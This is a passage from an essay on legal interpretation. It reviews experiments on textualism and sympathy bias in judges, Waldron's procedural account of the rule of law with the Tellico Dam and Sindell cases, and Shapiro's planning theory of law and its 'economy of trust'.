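### Lawyers and people who need to agree

*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen et al., 2022) compared people in 15 countries and found that they generally put a rule's letter ahead of its spirit. This tendency was much stronger in some countries than in others, because moral views affected verdicts to different degrees. Legal experts were more inclined than lay people to disregard their moral view of the act altogether.

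The same researchers also had pairs of people play a game that rewarded them for giving the same verdict without communicating. This made the players stick more closely to the literal meaning. A player who suspects that her partner has different views about dogs or phones can still expect him to read the same words. Normative positivists claim that a text helps people coordinate in this way, and the result is some evidence that people do use texts like this when they have a reason to agree. A judge sitting alone has less reason to seek agreement, unless she expects a higher court to review her decision or other judges to follow it.

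Other work also suggests training helps. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* compared 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal attorneys and 64 other people. Gruesome descriptions influenced the judges and attorneys less, and they were less biased when punishing accidental harm. But like the other participants, they overestimated the damage when someone had caused it on purpose.

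### Federal judges and sympathetic defendants

In *Heart Versus Head*, Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) gave judges hypothetical cases with either a sympathetic or an unsympathetic litigant. In one case, which Katz (2026) describes in *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, judges had to decide whether a man who pasted a fake visa into a genuine passport had forged an identification document. Half read that he had entered the country to track down someone who had stolen from a drug cartel, and the rest read that he had come to earn money for his nine-year-old daughter's liver transplant. His motive influenced the judges' answers. It might matter to his sentence, but it has nothing to do with the meaning of forgery.

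Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges a more realistic task. Each judge spent 55 minutes on an appeal taken from a real case at an international tribunal. The researchers varied whether a weak precedent helped or hurt the defendant, and which of two defendants the judge read about. The differences between the defendants were legally irrelevant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the choice of defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the decision under appeal differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

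This is alarming, but 32 judges is a very small sample. If 16 saw each version of the precedent, the difference in the proportion upholding the decision would have had to be about 35 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance. The precedent was also weak enough that a conscientious judge could reasonably set it aside, so the result doesn't show that judges would ignore a clear statute. The effect of the defendant is harder to explain away, and the judges' reasons don't explain it, which is worrying for anyone who relies on published reasons to keep judges honest.

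In a later experiment, reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected them. Some judges applied a rule and others a standard, so the experiment also bears on Campbell's demand for specific rules. The researchers found "at best weak evidence" that rules constrained the judges more than standards, or that the law mattered at all. With so few judges, they could have missed a useful effect, but normative positivists can't cite the study in their favour.

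In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), Spamann and Klöhn compared how 31 federal judges and 91 students from elite American law schools decided an appeal with the same design as in their 2016 study. Sympathy affected the judges' decisions but the law did not, and the students showed the opposite pattern. So Flanagan's results for Irish law students may not apply to judges. This difference is also hard to reconcile with the finding that legal expertise makes people more textualist, unless the effect of training fades after years on the bench or depends on the kind of case. Alternatively, the judges may have felt freer than the students to distinguish a weak precedent.

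### An instruction to follow the plain meaning

Katz tested whether telling people how to read a rule changes the effect of sympathy. He gave 262 lay Americans four cases in which the outcome depended on an ambiguous phrase. In one, an airline must pay $400 if the "commencement of flight" is at least eight hours late, whoever is at fault. The plane left the terminal 7 hours and 55 minutes late and took off 8 hours and 2 minutes late. Some participants read about a passenger who rarely complained and had suffered badly from the crew's negligence. Others read about a habitual complainer who had suffered little inconvenience from bad weather.

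Katz told each participant to focus on the plain meaning, to focus on what the legislature would have intended, or to take account of the most reasonable policy. Support for the sympathetic person was 21.7 percentage points higher than for the unsympathetic one among those told to focus on intention, and 26.4 points higher among those told to consider policy. Among those told to focus on plain meaning, it was 1.5 points lower, which is practically no difference. In a second experiment with 339 legal practitioners, sympathy had an effect in only two of the four cases, and the plain-meaning instruction again reduced it.

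This is the best experimental evidence so far that Campbell's and Scalia's advice can work, but it has limits. Katz gave nobody any legislative history or information about policy, so the other two groups had to guess. A judge with a detailed committee report might have less room for sympathy than they did. The plain-meaning instruction also didn't make the answers more predictable, and if anything it made them less so. People who ignore the passenger's character can still disagree about when a flight commences. The airline's eight-hour limit was precise, but applying it still depended on what "commences" meant.

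Telling people to follow the text is also different from relying on textualists to do so unprompted. In a separate study, Katz found no link between the method people preferred and how much sympathy swayed them. He also cites two studies of the US Supreme Court, one covering 632 workplace decisions from 1969 to 2003 and the other 120 disputes over statutes. Liberal and conservative justices both tended to use textual arguments for results that matched their politics. These were real cases without random assignment, so the justices' politics may not have caused the pattern. Still, it suggests that a judge can sincerely prefer textualism and find her own views in the text.

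### Disagreement about ordinary words

Even judges without any moral bias would need to know what a rule's words mean. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020), the legal scholar Kevin Tobia tested two tools that American judges favour for this, dictionaries and *corpora* (large searchable collections of texts). Some participants judged directly whether, say, an aeroplane is a vehicle, while others worked from a dictionary definition or from examples in a corpus. Neither tool reliably led people to the same answers as direct judgment. Participants using definitions tended to classify things broadly, because definitions cover unusual cases as well as typical ones. Those using a corpus tended to classify them narrowly, because people write more often about typical vehicles.

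The choice between a dictionary and a corpus can therefore decide a case, and a judge who wants a particular result can choose the source that supports it. *Traditional and Computational Canons* (Martínez, 2025) describes a longstanding question about whether judges cite dictionaries and canons in a sincere search for ordinary meaning or as "window-dressing". Tobia's results don't answer that question, but they show that honest judges could disagree too, which makes decisions harder to predict even where morality plays no part.

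### Influence and need

Flanagan and colleagues say their findings challenge legal positivism and the idea that people can apply rules mechanically. But even if moral judgment influences a verdict, that doesn't show that people need it to reach one. A football referee may favour the home side when the crowd is loud, but he doesn't need the crowd to tell whether the ball crossed the line. Likewise, the students could see that a guide dog was a dog whether or not they approved of its owner. The experiments show that people find it hard to ignore morality, which is a reason for training and supervision. When applying a word such as "reasonable", though, people may have only their moral judgment to rely on.

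It also doesn't follow that moral influence is always a mistake. Someone who lets the guide dog in may be right about what the owner meant to forbid, or right to disobey him. A normative positivist has to argue that the customers and the owner are still better off if the person at the door follows the rule, and these experiments don't test that.

It is also hard to say how large these effects are in real life. Researchers choose cases in which text and morality conflict, and nobody knows how common such cases are in court. Participants usually decided alone about imaginary people, with the facts settled and nothing at stake. Real judges hear argument from both sides, often discuss the case with colleagues, and can be reversed on appeal. These checks might reduce the influence of moral judgment, but real litigants also give judges more to sympathise with than a few lines of text.

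### What might help

Courts can give people time, ask for reasons and tell them to follow the rule's wording. Katz reports that other studies have reduced bias by having people write down their decisions, deliberate first or sign a declaration of impartiality. But Spamann and Klöhn's experiment with judges showed that written reasons are not enough. A court could also separate the question of guilt from the question of punishment, so that a judge who pities the defendant can give a lighter sentence.

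A panel of judges will depart from the text less often than a single judge if most people already follow it. After the delay in Flanagan's fourth experiment, participants found a violation by someone who had kept to the words of the rule 26 per cent of the time on average. If three judges each have that chance of finding a violation and vote independently, a majority will find one about 17 per cent of the time. But 52 per cent of Struchiner's volunteers excused the guide dog, and a panel of three people like them would excuse it 53 per cent of the time, because majority voting can't correct a moral reaction that most of the judges share.

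The people who write rules can sometimes prevent the conflict. In the fourth experiment, participants were nearly unanimous whenever a rule's words and purpose led to the same answer, even with four seconds to decide. If the restaurant's sign said "No dogs except guide dogs", the waiter wouldn't have to choose between the rule and the blind customer, though the owner would have to think of guide dogs in advance.

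## Why did Waldron put argument at the centre of the rule of law?

In 2001 Waldron thought it valuable to keep legal judgment separate from moral judgment. From 2008 he argued that a system in which people can't argue in court about what the law means hardly counts as a legal system, though he accepted that such arguments make law less certain. He came to this view by thinking about the *rule of law*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law*, he describes this ideal as requiring people in authority to act within a framework of established public norms, not on their own preferences.

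Many legal philosophers treat what law is as a separate question from the rule of law, and answer it first. Waldron (2008), in *The Concept and the Rule of Law*, thinks this has made them careless. He calls it "casual positivism" to count almost any centralised system of command and control as a legal system. Suppose a general seizes the capital, reads out orders on the radio and has his soldiers shoot anyone who disobeys. Anyone with a radio can identify his orders without making a moral judgment. A casual positivist would call them law, perhaps very bad law, but Waldron would say that the general doesn't yet have a legal system. In later work, quoted in Thomas Bustamante's review for Jotwell, Waldron compares directing people this way to herding cows with a cattle prod.

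### Five marks of a legal system

Waldron names five features that a system of government needs before it deserves the name of law.

- *Courts* apply the society's norms to particular cases through hearings, in which an impartial person listens to evidence and argument from both sides.
- *General public norms* cover whole classes of people and are open to everyone, so that most people can apply them to their own conduct without waiting for an order.
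- *Positivity* means that human beings made the law and can change it.
- *Orientation to the public good* means that lawmakers at least claim to act for the whole society. They may fail or lie, but a general who says that his orders are meant to enrich his family doesn't even make the claim.
- *Systematicity* means that the norms are supposed to fit together, so a judge who applies a new statute has to work out how it affects the older ones.

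None of these features guarantees that a law is just. A legislature in a country with all five could pass a cruel tax, and the tax would still be law. So Waldron doesn't agree with the natural lawyers who deny that an unjust statute is law.

Waldron's insistence on courts is more controversial. Hart thought that a legal system needs rules empowering someone to decide authoritatively whether a person has broken a rule. Raz wrote of bodies that determine people's legal position and whose decisions bind even when wrong. In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011), Waldron objects that both define courts by the decisions they produce. A secret military commission that decided a prisoner's fate in his absence would meet either definition. He thinks most people would say that a country with only such commissions has no legal system, just as they would say a country without free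 elections is not a democracy.

People may talk that way, but they also talk of Nazi law, and a historian still needs a word for what the secret commission applied. Hart preferred a wide concept of law partly for this reason. Waldron's stronger claim is about what governments owe people, and it doesn't depend on what we call "law".

### Settled rules and fair hearings

Discussions of the rule of law often start from Lon Fuller's view that laws should be general, public, prospective, intelligible, consistent, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and that officials should follow them. Waldron agrees, but points out that a government could do all this without ever letting anyone answer a charge. He therefore adds ten procedural requirements for cases where the government imposes a penalty, stigma or serious loss. They include an impartial tribunal, an independent judge with legal training,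 representation by a lawyer, the chance to confront witnesses and to argue about what the law means, reasons that respond to those arguments, and some right of appeal.

When lawyers demanded the rule of law for the detainees at Guantánamo Bay, they were asking mainly for hearings. Clear rules on detention mattered there because they would give a prisoner something to argue from. Waldron remarks that nobody wanted the rules made clearer to help terrorists plan around them.

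Waldron values hearings because they show respect for the person being judged. He says that a person has her own view of what she did and whether the norm covers it, so applying a norm to her is different from deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house. In the case of the tenant whose landlord must give 60 days' notice, a court that counted the days correctly and evicted her without hearing her might reach the right result, but it would be treating her much as it would treat a dilapidated house.

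A hearing can also make the law less predictable. If the tenant's lawyer may argue that the 60-day rule has to fit with an older statute protecting families in winter, the landlord can't be sure of getting his flat back in January, even though he counted correctly too. Waldron accepts that arguments can undermine the certainty that settled rules provide, and he calls the tension "largely unavoidable".

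Waldron also tries to show that people who want settled rules should want argument as well. The economist Friedrich Hayek valued predictable law because it lets a person run his own life and business. Waldron replies that someone who cares that much about his freedom won't just accept an official's claim that he has broken the law. He will want to give his side, the prosecutor will answer, and they will be arguing about the law.

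This is a good argument for a right to be heard, but it doesn't show how wide-ranging the arguments in court should be. A businessman can dispute the evidence, or the meaning of a word, without asking the court to consider the spirit of the law as a whole. Campbell could accept all ten of Waldron's requirements and still say that the judge should apply the clear text after hearing everyone.

### A dam, a fish and an untraceable pill

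Two American cases that Waldron uses show how much can remain in dispute after everyone has found the law.

In 1967 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, started building the Tellico Dam. In 1973 a zoologist found a three-inch fish called the snail darter in the river, and a few months later Congress passed the Endangered Species Act. Section 7 required federal agencies to make sure actions they "authorized, funded, or carried out" did not jeopardise an endangered species. By the time *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* reached the Supreme Court in 1978, the dam was almost finished and had cost more than $100 million. Congress had kept funding it, although its committees knew about the fish.

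Both sides were reading the same statutes, and the Authority no longer seriously disputed that the dam would destroy the fish's known habitat. They disagreed about whether the law forbade the Authority to finish the dam. The Court held, by six votes to three, that it did. Chief Justice Warren Burger found no exception in section 7 for projects already under way, and refused to treat the later spending votes as an implied repeal. Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, read "actions" to mean those an agency could still decide about, not a dam that was practically complete, and thought Congress could not have intended such an absurd result.

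A source-based test identifies both the Endangered Species Act and the spending acts as law, but it doesn't determine how one affects the other. That question arises because lawyers expect statutes to make sense together. A textualist could answer that Burger's reading was better and that the Authority should have asked Congress for an amendment. That seems right about this statute, but three justices read the same words and disagreed with him.

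In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court had no statute to apply. Judith Sindell had developed a malignant tumour and blamed DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and decades later she could not find out which had made her mother's pills. A person who sues for an injury normally has to prove who caused it, so the trial court dismissed her case. On appeal, the judges assumed her account of the facts was true and asked whether the law gave her a claim.

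The lawyers argued over the same precedents. In one of them, from 1948, two hunters had carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't tell whose it was, and the court made both hunters liable unless one could clear himself. One could take the case to mean that a careless defendant, rather than an innocent victim, should bear the loss when proof is missing. But one could also take it to cover only cases where everyone who might have caused the injury is in court, which was true of the two hunters but not of 200 drug companies.

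The court extended the principle by four votes to three. If Sindell sued companies that together had a substantial share of the market, each would pay in proportion to its own share. A company that had sold 10 per cent of the drug would owe 10 per cent of the damages unless it proved that it couldn't have made her mother's pills. The dissenters objected that a company might have to pay someone it had never harmed, and that such a large change should be left to the legislature.

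A positivist would describe *Sindell* as a court making new law to fill a gap. Waldron insists that lawyers in such cases present competing views of what the law already is, and are not simply lobbying for a change. They do talk that way, but a lawyer who wants a new rule has a motive to present it as the true meaning of an old one, so the way lawyers argue doesn't show that the law already contained an answer. In any event, no drug company in 1950 could have looked up the rule that it would owe damages by market share. Bentham objected to judge-made law for this reason, comparing it to the way a man trains his dog by waiting until it misbehaves and then beating it.

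### Thoughtful drivers and vague signs

Waldron extended the argument from hearings to the wording of laws in a lecture that the British Academy (2011) published as *Thoughtfulness and the Rule of Law*. He starts from Plato's complaint that law is like a stubborn, stupid person who allows no questioning of his rules even when circumstances have changed. Defenders of the rule of law often accept this rigidity for the sake of predictability, but Waldron thinks they needn't, because law contains standards as well as rules.

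His main example is a requirement to drive at a "reasonable" speed. He points out that the driver is the first person who has to apply it. In New Zealand, where Waldron learned to drive, signs marked "Limited Speed Zone" required drivers to suit their speed to the circumstances. He argues that such a sign does give guidance. A driver who sees it knows that she should now check the weather and the road and adjust her speed, which she might not otherwise have done.

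Waldron mentions the Montana decision but doesn't say whether he thinks it was right. Rudy Stanko's case shows the weakness in Waldron's account, because a driver may think hard about her speed and still get a ticket from a patrolman who judges it differently. Waldron (2016) recognises this problem in *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, where he says that evaluative terms work best where there is good reason to expect citizens and officials to apply them in the same way, and worst where there is good reason to expect them not to. This concession is important because it makes the case for a standard depend on how far people actually agree.

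Hayek later suspected that a judge guided by widely shared views of justice might be more predictable than one confined to the written rules. Waldron calls this "a challenging possibility". It could be true of a small trading community where everybody knows what counts as sharp practice. It is much less likely where people disagree about justice, and Waldron had already written a book arguing that they do.

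Waldron also defends moral standards. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids "inhuman or degrading" treatment. As courts decide cases, officials can compile a list of banned practices, such as shackling prisoners, and consult it instead of asking whether a practice is degrading. In the British Academy lecture, Waldron fears that the list will replace the Convention's words. His fear is reasonable, since an interrogator could pick a method that no court has yet considered. But a prison guard also needs to know what he may do. A state can have both the list and the general ban, much as Montana kept its old standard alongside its speed limits.

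### What remained of the earlier view

Waldron's 2023 book *Thoughtfulness and the Rule of Law* takes its title from the lecture and reprints eleven of his essays with a new introduction. In it, he defends the use of human intelligence in applying law against the charge that this replaces the rule of law with the arbitrary rule of people. Bustamante finds much of the book close to Dworkin, and credits Waldron with a fuller account of why citizens' own reasoning about law is part of their dignity. Readers may find the book very different from Waldron's work of 1999 and 2001.

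Waldron had kept more of the earlier view than the title suggests. In 2011 he still called the rule of law "the rule of positive law", and he made fun of people who treat the framing of a constitution as a superhuman event. He thought a legislature, not a courtroom, was the right place to settle general questions for a society. A person facing a penalty must be able to contest it in court, but it doesn't follow that courts should strike down statutes. He says the rule of law is neutral on that question. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he criticises Locke for saying that a statute which takes property without consent is invalid. He relies on the old argument from disagreement, that people who dispute natural rights to property would then also dispute which statutes are law.

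Waldron's view has changed on what happens after the judge has found the statute. He now regards arguing about its meaning as the ordinary business of law, and criticises positivists for treating it as an occasional nuisance caused by unclear words. He also says that people can dispute whether a proposition has legal authority by appealing to the coherence of the law as a whole. If some propositions are law because they make the best sense of the rest, a source-based test can't identify all of the law, which a normative positivist can't accept. Waldron still holds that elected assemblies should make the law and that nobody should test its validity by its justice, but he has largely given up hope that judges can find out what it requires without evaluation.

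He had also said in 2006 that a procedure for settling disagreements must not reignite them, and a court hearing can seem to do that. The lecture contains a partial reply. In politics one person may begin from God and another from utility, but opponents in court have to begin from the same statutes and precedents. The lawyers for the Tellico Dam couldn't simply say that electricity matters more than a fish, but had to make that case through section 7. A text that definite confines the argument well, though one that requires only fairness hardly confines it at all.

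### Do standards hand politics to judges?

Law & Liberty's *Thinking About the Rule of Law*, a review of the 2023 book, criticises Waldron by drawing on his earlier work. The reviewer quotes the first line of *Law and Disagreement*, "There are many of us, and we disagree", and asks who should then decide whether a leader has acted reasonably. His example is a constitution that allows limits on freedom of assembly only where they are "necessary in a democratic society". Courts in several countries read this as requiring a "pressing social need" and a proportionate response. The reviewer thinks a judge can apply such words only by consulting her own policy preferences. He concludes that the rule of law should keep closely to rules and leave standards to politics, and that Waldron used to see this more clearly.

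Waldron could answer that a standard limits what a judge may consider. A judge applying "degrading" must look for one kind of wrong, so she may not uphold a punishment because it is cheap or strike it down because it is unpopular. She must also listen to both sides and give reasons that respond to them. But "necessary" narrows the question much less than "degrading" does, and judges' written reasons can leave out what influenced them, as Spamann and Klöhn's experiment suggested.

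His best answer is that argument in court need not give judges the last word. After the Supreme Court stopped the Tellico Dam, Congress passed an exemption in 1979 and the Authority closed the gates. The fish's defenders had been heard in court, and elected politicians openly took responsibility for overriding the judges' reading of the law. This answer works wherever a legislature can reply by ordinary statute, but not for constitutional rights that courts enforce against the legislature. Waldron accepts that courtroom argument has a greater effect on public decisions in a country like the United States, which has such rights. For those countries the reviewer's objection stands, and Waldron's own argument from disagreement is the best statement of it.

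The reviewer's alternative also has a drawback. Someone who wants to organise a march can't easily tell in advance whether a court will think it "necessary" to ban it. Under a rule against all marches of more than 50 people, she would know exactly what was allowed, but in court she could dispute only the number of marchers.

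## How much should interpreters be trusted?

Whether lawmakers should give judges a word like "necessary" to apply depends partly on how well they expect judges to use it. Scott Shapiro, an American legal philosopher, built a theory of law around this idea in *Legality* (2011). He thinks that laws are plans, and that people who make plans trust some participants more than others. He concludes that a judge interpreting a law should take as much freedom as the designers of her legal system trusted her with, which may be a lot or very little.

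Shapiro had sketched the argument in a 2007 essay on the dispute between Hart and Dworkin. He is an exclusive positivist, so his claim is about what law is, not what it ought to be. But his reason for keeping morality out of the identification of law is close to Waldron's reason for wanting it kept out. People gain very little from having a law if they have to answer a moral question again to find out what the law requires.

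### Plans and the questions they settle

Shapiro says a community needs law when it has many moral problems whose solutions are complex, contentious or arbitrary. A city rationing water in a drought might have all three difficulties. It's hard to work out how much water hospitals and farms need, people disagree about whether farmers should come before gardeners, and somebody has to choose which streets may use hoses on which days. A million people can't sort this out by talking, as ten neighbours might, so officials plan for them. A *master plan*, usually a constitution, establishes who may plan for whom.

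A plan can work even if some people it covers dislike its aims. In *Whom Should You Trust*, a review of the book, Crocker (2011) uses the example of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and Ollie's Barbecue, a restaurant in Birmingham, Alabama, that wanted to turn some customers away because of their race. Its owners could keep their opinions but had to serve those customers, because the plan gave officials and courts the job of enforcing it.

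A plan saves people from deliberating only if they can read it without going through the same deliberation. Shapiro's principle is therefore that if a plan exists to settle a question, the answer to that question can't help determine the plan's existence or content. His broader version, the *general logic of planning*, applies to systems of plans. Under it, people can't interpret a plan by answering a question that that plan or any other in the system exists to settle.

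Suppose two flatmates, Ana and Ben, keep arguing about food. Ana thinks $300 a month is enough and Ben wants to spend $500, so they write down a budget of $400 for groceries. Since Ben is an impulsive shopper, they add that any other purchase over $50 needs both of them to agree. In the third week the grocery money runs out, and Ben says the budget must allow $500, because that's what sensible people spend. He is using his opinion about how much they should spend to decide what the budget says. If he may do that, Ana may read the same budget as allowing only $300.

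The next month, Ben brings home a $90 pasta machine. He says it counts as groceries, because he knows about cooking and deserves some leeway. The $50 rule settled how far the flatmates would trust each other to spend alone, but Ben has used his own answer to that question to interpret the word "groceries". Although he isn't reopening the question of how much to spend on food this time, the general logic of planning also rules out interpreting the rule this way.

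Ben still has other arguments. He can point out that Ana bought a frying pan with the grocery money in May and called it groceries. He can even make some moral arguments. If they had agreed not to buy eggs from farms that treat hens cruelly, they would have settled that cruelty matters but not which farms are cruel, so Ben could judge a particular farm without reopening the agreement.

Inclusive positivists can therefore accept the principle and still say that a legal system may contain moral tests. Shapiro would answer that a judge who applies such a test is making a further plan, because the existing one doesn't settle the matter. That is a reasonable description, but the budget example doesn't require it.

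### Three steps to a method

The Tellico Dam case shows why judges need more than the principle. As Shapiro describes it, Chief Justice Burger and Justice Powell agreed that the Endangered Species Act was valid and that stopping the dam would be terribly wasteful. But they started from opposite presumptions. Burger would follow the plain meaning of a statute to an absurd result unless compelling evidence showed that Congress hadn't intended that result. Powell would do so only if compelling evidence showed that Congress had intended it.

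Dworkin argued that positivists can't explain disagreements about how to interpret the law. If the tests of law rest on agreement among officials, then no test exists where officials disagree, and neither side can be right. Shapiro replies that officials don't need to agree on a method of interpretation. It is enough if the legal system's designers agreed on its purpose and on whom to trust with which tasks. Judges can then disagree about which method suits that system, and some of them can be wrong.

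Shapiro calls this distribution of trust and distrust the system's *economy of trust*. *Legality* describes three steps by which a judge uses it to choose an interpretive method: specification, extraction and evaluation.

First, she *specifies* what each method demands of an interpreter. To follow plain meaning, the interpreter must read well, and other people can check the work fairly easily. To follow a statute's purpose, the interpreter must identify the purpose, foresee which ruling would serve it, and resist replacing it with a purpose they like better. To use Dworkin's method, the interpreter must find the principles that best fit and justify their country's legal practice, which takes considerable philosophical ability and a good deal of time.

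Next, she *extracts* the designers' attitudes from the institutions they built. If they gave some officials broad powers and few duties, they probably trusted them. If they divided a power among many people and left each little discretion, they probably didn't. They may have doubted people's competence or their character. Requiring a judge to consult an engineer before declaring a bridge safe suggests doubts about the judge's competence, while barring her from hearing her brother's case suggests doubts about her character. Only attitudes that influenced the design count, so a founder's private contempt for lawyers is irrelevant if it didn't affect the courts he helped create.

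Finally, she *evaluates* which method would best serve the aims the designers gave her, assuming she has the competence and character they credited her with. She has to assume this even if she thinks they underrated her.

### A distrustful constitution and a trusted agency

Shapiro's main example of distrustful designers is the generation that wrote the US Constitution. According to a review in the magazine Berfrois, he traces how Americans lost faith in legislatures as a check on the executive, turned to direct popular involvement, and eventually settled on the separation of powers. James Madison wanted the members of each branch to have the legal means and the personal motives to resist the others.

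Shapiro thinks this history counts against Dworkin's method in the United States. The method works well only if judges have good will and sound philosophical judgment, and people who expected officials to grab power would hardly have relied on that. But rejecting Dworkin's method doesn't show that textualism is right. Law & Liberty's review of *Legality* describes an enormous middle ground between giving interpreters some freedom and asking them to do moral philosophy.

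In the Tellico Dam case, the steps seem to favour Burger's approach. Powell's requires a judge to decide when a result is absurd, which is hard to do without asking how much a small fish is worth. The designers here include the Congress of 1973, which let ordinary citizens sue federal agencies that broke the Endangered Species Act. Congress evidently didn't trust the agencies to police themselves, and a generous exception for nearly finished projects would have given agencies a reason to build quickly.

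Crocker's example of high trust is the regulation of air and water. Congress left much of the detail to expert officials instead of writing detailed limits itself. In 1977 Congress required factories in polluted areas to get a permit before building or modifying a major "source" of pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency later let states treat a whole factory as one source, so that a company could replace a boiler without a permit if it cut pollution elsewhere on the site. Environmentalists argued that each boiler was a source. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld the agency's reading because the statute was unclear and the reading was reasonable.

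Someone applying Shapiro's steps could defend that result. Choosing between the readings required knowledge of pollution and industrial costs, and Congress had given the agency broad powers to make rules about both. The agency could therefore choose the reading that best served the statute's purposes, while a judge without that expertise should defer. So the agency and the judge may properly interpret the same word by different methods. The agency asks what would serve clean air and economic growth, and the judge asks only whether the agency has stayed within the text.

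### Who decides how far to trust a judge?

A judge could ignore the designers' view of her and ask herself how wise and honest she is. Shapiro calls this the *God's-eye* method and rejects it for most purposes. The designers have already decided how far to trust her, and if she decides again she undoes part of what they settled, as Ben did with his pasta machine. Shapiro makes the same complaint about Dworkin's method, which requires judges to answer a series of moral questions and which he calls, in a passage that Crocker quotes, "precisely the disease that the law aims to cure".

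The method also carries a practical risk, because an overconfident judge is more likely than a modest one to give herself extra discretion, and she may be the judge who least deserves it.

The objection also applies to some defences of textualism. Scalia and the early Vermeule both defended it partly by pointing to judges' weaknesses, such as their prejudices or their lack of time and expertise. On Shapiro's theory, even if they were right about judges, it matters whether the legal system's designers agreed. In a country whose founders admired judges and gave them wide powers to do justice, a judge who kept strictly to the text would be substituting her own, less trusting view of judges for the founders' view.

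Shapiro limits his claim to systems in which most officials accept the rules because they respect the people who made them. In what he calls an *opportunistic* system, officials accept the rules because they think the rules are good, whoever made them, so the designers' opinion of judges has no special standing. According to Crocker, Shapiro suggests that the United States resembles the first kind without ruling out the second. American officials probably include many of both kinds, and it's unclear what proportion would make the system opportunistic.

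### Designers who disagree

Legal systems usually have many designers. Shapiro counts as a designer everyone whose changes to the institutions are still in force, including those who made later amendments. When the designers' attitudes conflict, he advises the interpreter to keep the most recent ones and revise the older ones as little as possible.

Shapiro's advice is hard to apply. When the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference to agencies in 2024, it relied mainly on a 1946 act that requires courts reviewing agencies' actions to decide "all relevant questions of law". The Congress of 1946 apparently trusted judges with those questions, and the Congress of 1977 gave an environmental agency broad powers. Shapiro's advice favours the later Congress only if that Congress meant to trust the agency to interpret unclear words as well as to make rules. The Court accepted that Congress can give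 an agency such discretion, but refused to infer it from unclear wording.

Crocker uses the Eleventh Amendment to argue that attitudes of trust can be just as indeterminate as the laws they are supposed to clarify. In 1793 the Supreme Court let a citizen of South Carolina sue the state of Georgia in federal court. The amendment reversed this by barring suits against a state by citizens of other states. In 1890 the Court also barred a man from suing his own state, although the amendment doesn't mention such suits. The judges may have respected a general distrust of federal courts that lay behind the amendment, or they may have invented that distrust.

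Shapiro admits in *Legality* that an interpreter must construct a single view out of scattered attitudes rather than simply find one. That weakens his claim that she is only looking for social facts. If two constructions fit the history equally well, she will be tempted to choose the more sensible one. If she does, she is doing something like what Dworkin recommends.

Shapiro gives a partial answer in his 2007 essay. He accepts that some disputes about method can't be resolved because the designers shared too few understandings, though even limited shared understandings can rule out some methods. He adds that a theory of law must explain why it makes sense for lawyers to have these disputes, but need not resolve them. This is a fair reply to Dworkin, but a judge still has to rule on the dam. Anyone who wants law to give people a common answer will need more than an explanation of why people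 disagree.

### Distrust that outlives its reasons

Designers can also misjudge people, or judge them correctly at first and be wrong later. Crocker asks why officials should obey a reconstruction of old attitudes when practice has shown who is reliable. He would treat a constitution as a rough guide that people revise as they go. Shapiro leaves some room for change, because later designers can redistribute trust and officials may depart from a plan for compelling reasons. If Ben becomes careful with money, he and Ana can easily agree to drop the $50 rule. Amending the US Constitution is harder, since it requires two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and it last happened in 1992.

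Crocker is right that judges may have to work under suspicions nobody holds any more. But his remedy is risky if the plan restrains the same officials who revise it. Ben may well have become careful, but Ana should have a say in deciding whether he has. A legislature can often have that say through an ordinary statute. If it has come to trust judges, it can give them a broader standard to apply.

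### Are laws much like plans?

*Planning for Legality*, Waldron's (2011) review of Shapiro's book, treats theories of law as comparisons. Natural lawyers compare laws to moral propositions, such as "killing is wrong". Austin compared them to commands backed by threats. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes compared them to predictions, so New York's 55-mile-per-hour speed limit is a prediction that courts will fine people who drive faster. Shapiro compares them to plans. Waldron concludes that planning can illuminate the subject "without necessarily blinding us to other analogies and other sources of insight" (quoted by the bookseller World of Books).

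That is generous, but Shapiro needs laws to be plans, or close enough to plans that the logic of planning governs them. Crocker doubts that this logic covers rules that a legislature passes one at a time to satisfy particular interests. Schauer (2010), in *The Best Laid Plans*, objects that Shapiro neglects coercion, although law often makes people do what they don't want to do. Celano points out that plans are already a kind of norm, so calling laws plans may only change the wording.

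Custom is a particular problem because nobody designed it. Shapiro calls customary rules "plan-like", but his method of interpretation relies on the attitudes of a system's designers. He concedes in his 2007 essay that a purely customary system may have no underlying ideology, and that disputes about method would be impossible in such a system. Officials who later work out a rationale for the custom can count as its designers. Bentham complained that the common law had no known author, and on Shapiro's account its authors would often be the judges whose freedom the interpreter is trying to measure.

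A review for Jotwell raises a worry closer to Waldron's later work. Law also lets people frame deep moral disagreements, argue about them and change their positions while government carries on. A household budget has done its job when Ana and Ben stop arguing, but if Waldron is right about the rule of law, a legal system that stopped people arguing about what its norms mean would have lost something valuable. Shapiro can say that hearings are part of the plan and that the designers trusted courts to run them. Describing the arguments in those hearings mainly as threats to a settlement would still be misleading.

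### From the nature of law to advice for judges

Sherwin (2014), in *Legality and Rationality*, agrees with Shapiro that rules exist to settle controversy but thinks Shapiro puts trust in the wrong place. If Ana and Ben ask a friend to write their budget, they want the friend's decision, so "groceries" means whatever the friend meant by it, however reliable Ben is. If the friend writes "a reasonable amount", she leaves them to make a further plan within that limit, and Ben's reasonableness matters only in that case. Sherwin concludes that communities trust planners, not interpreters.

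This fits normative positivism rather well, because the legislature decides how far to trust interpreters when it chooses between "60 days" and "a fair period". But Sherwin accepts that a group of lawmakers may have no single intended meaning. Judges then need another way to interpret the law, and the designers may have had good reason to keep less reliable judges close to its wording.

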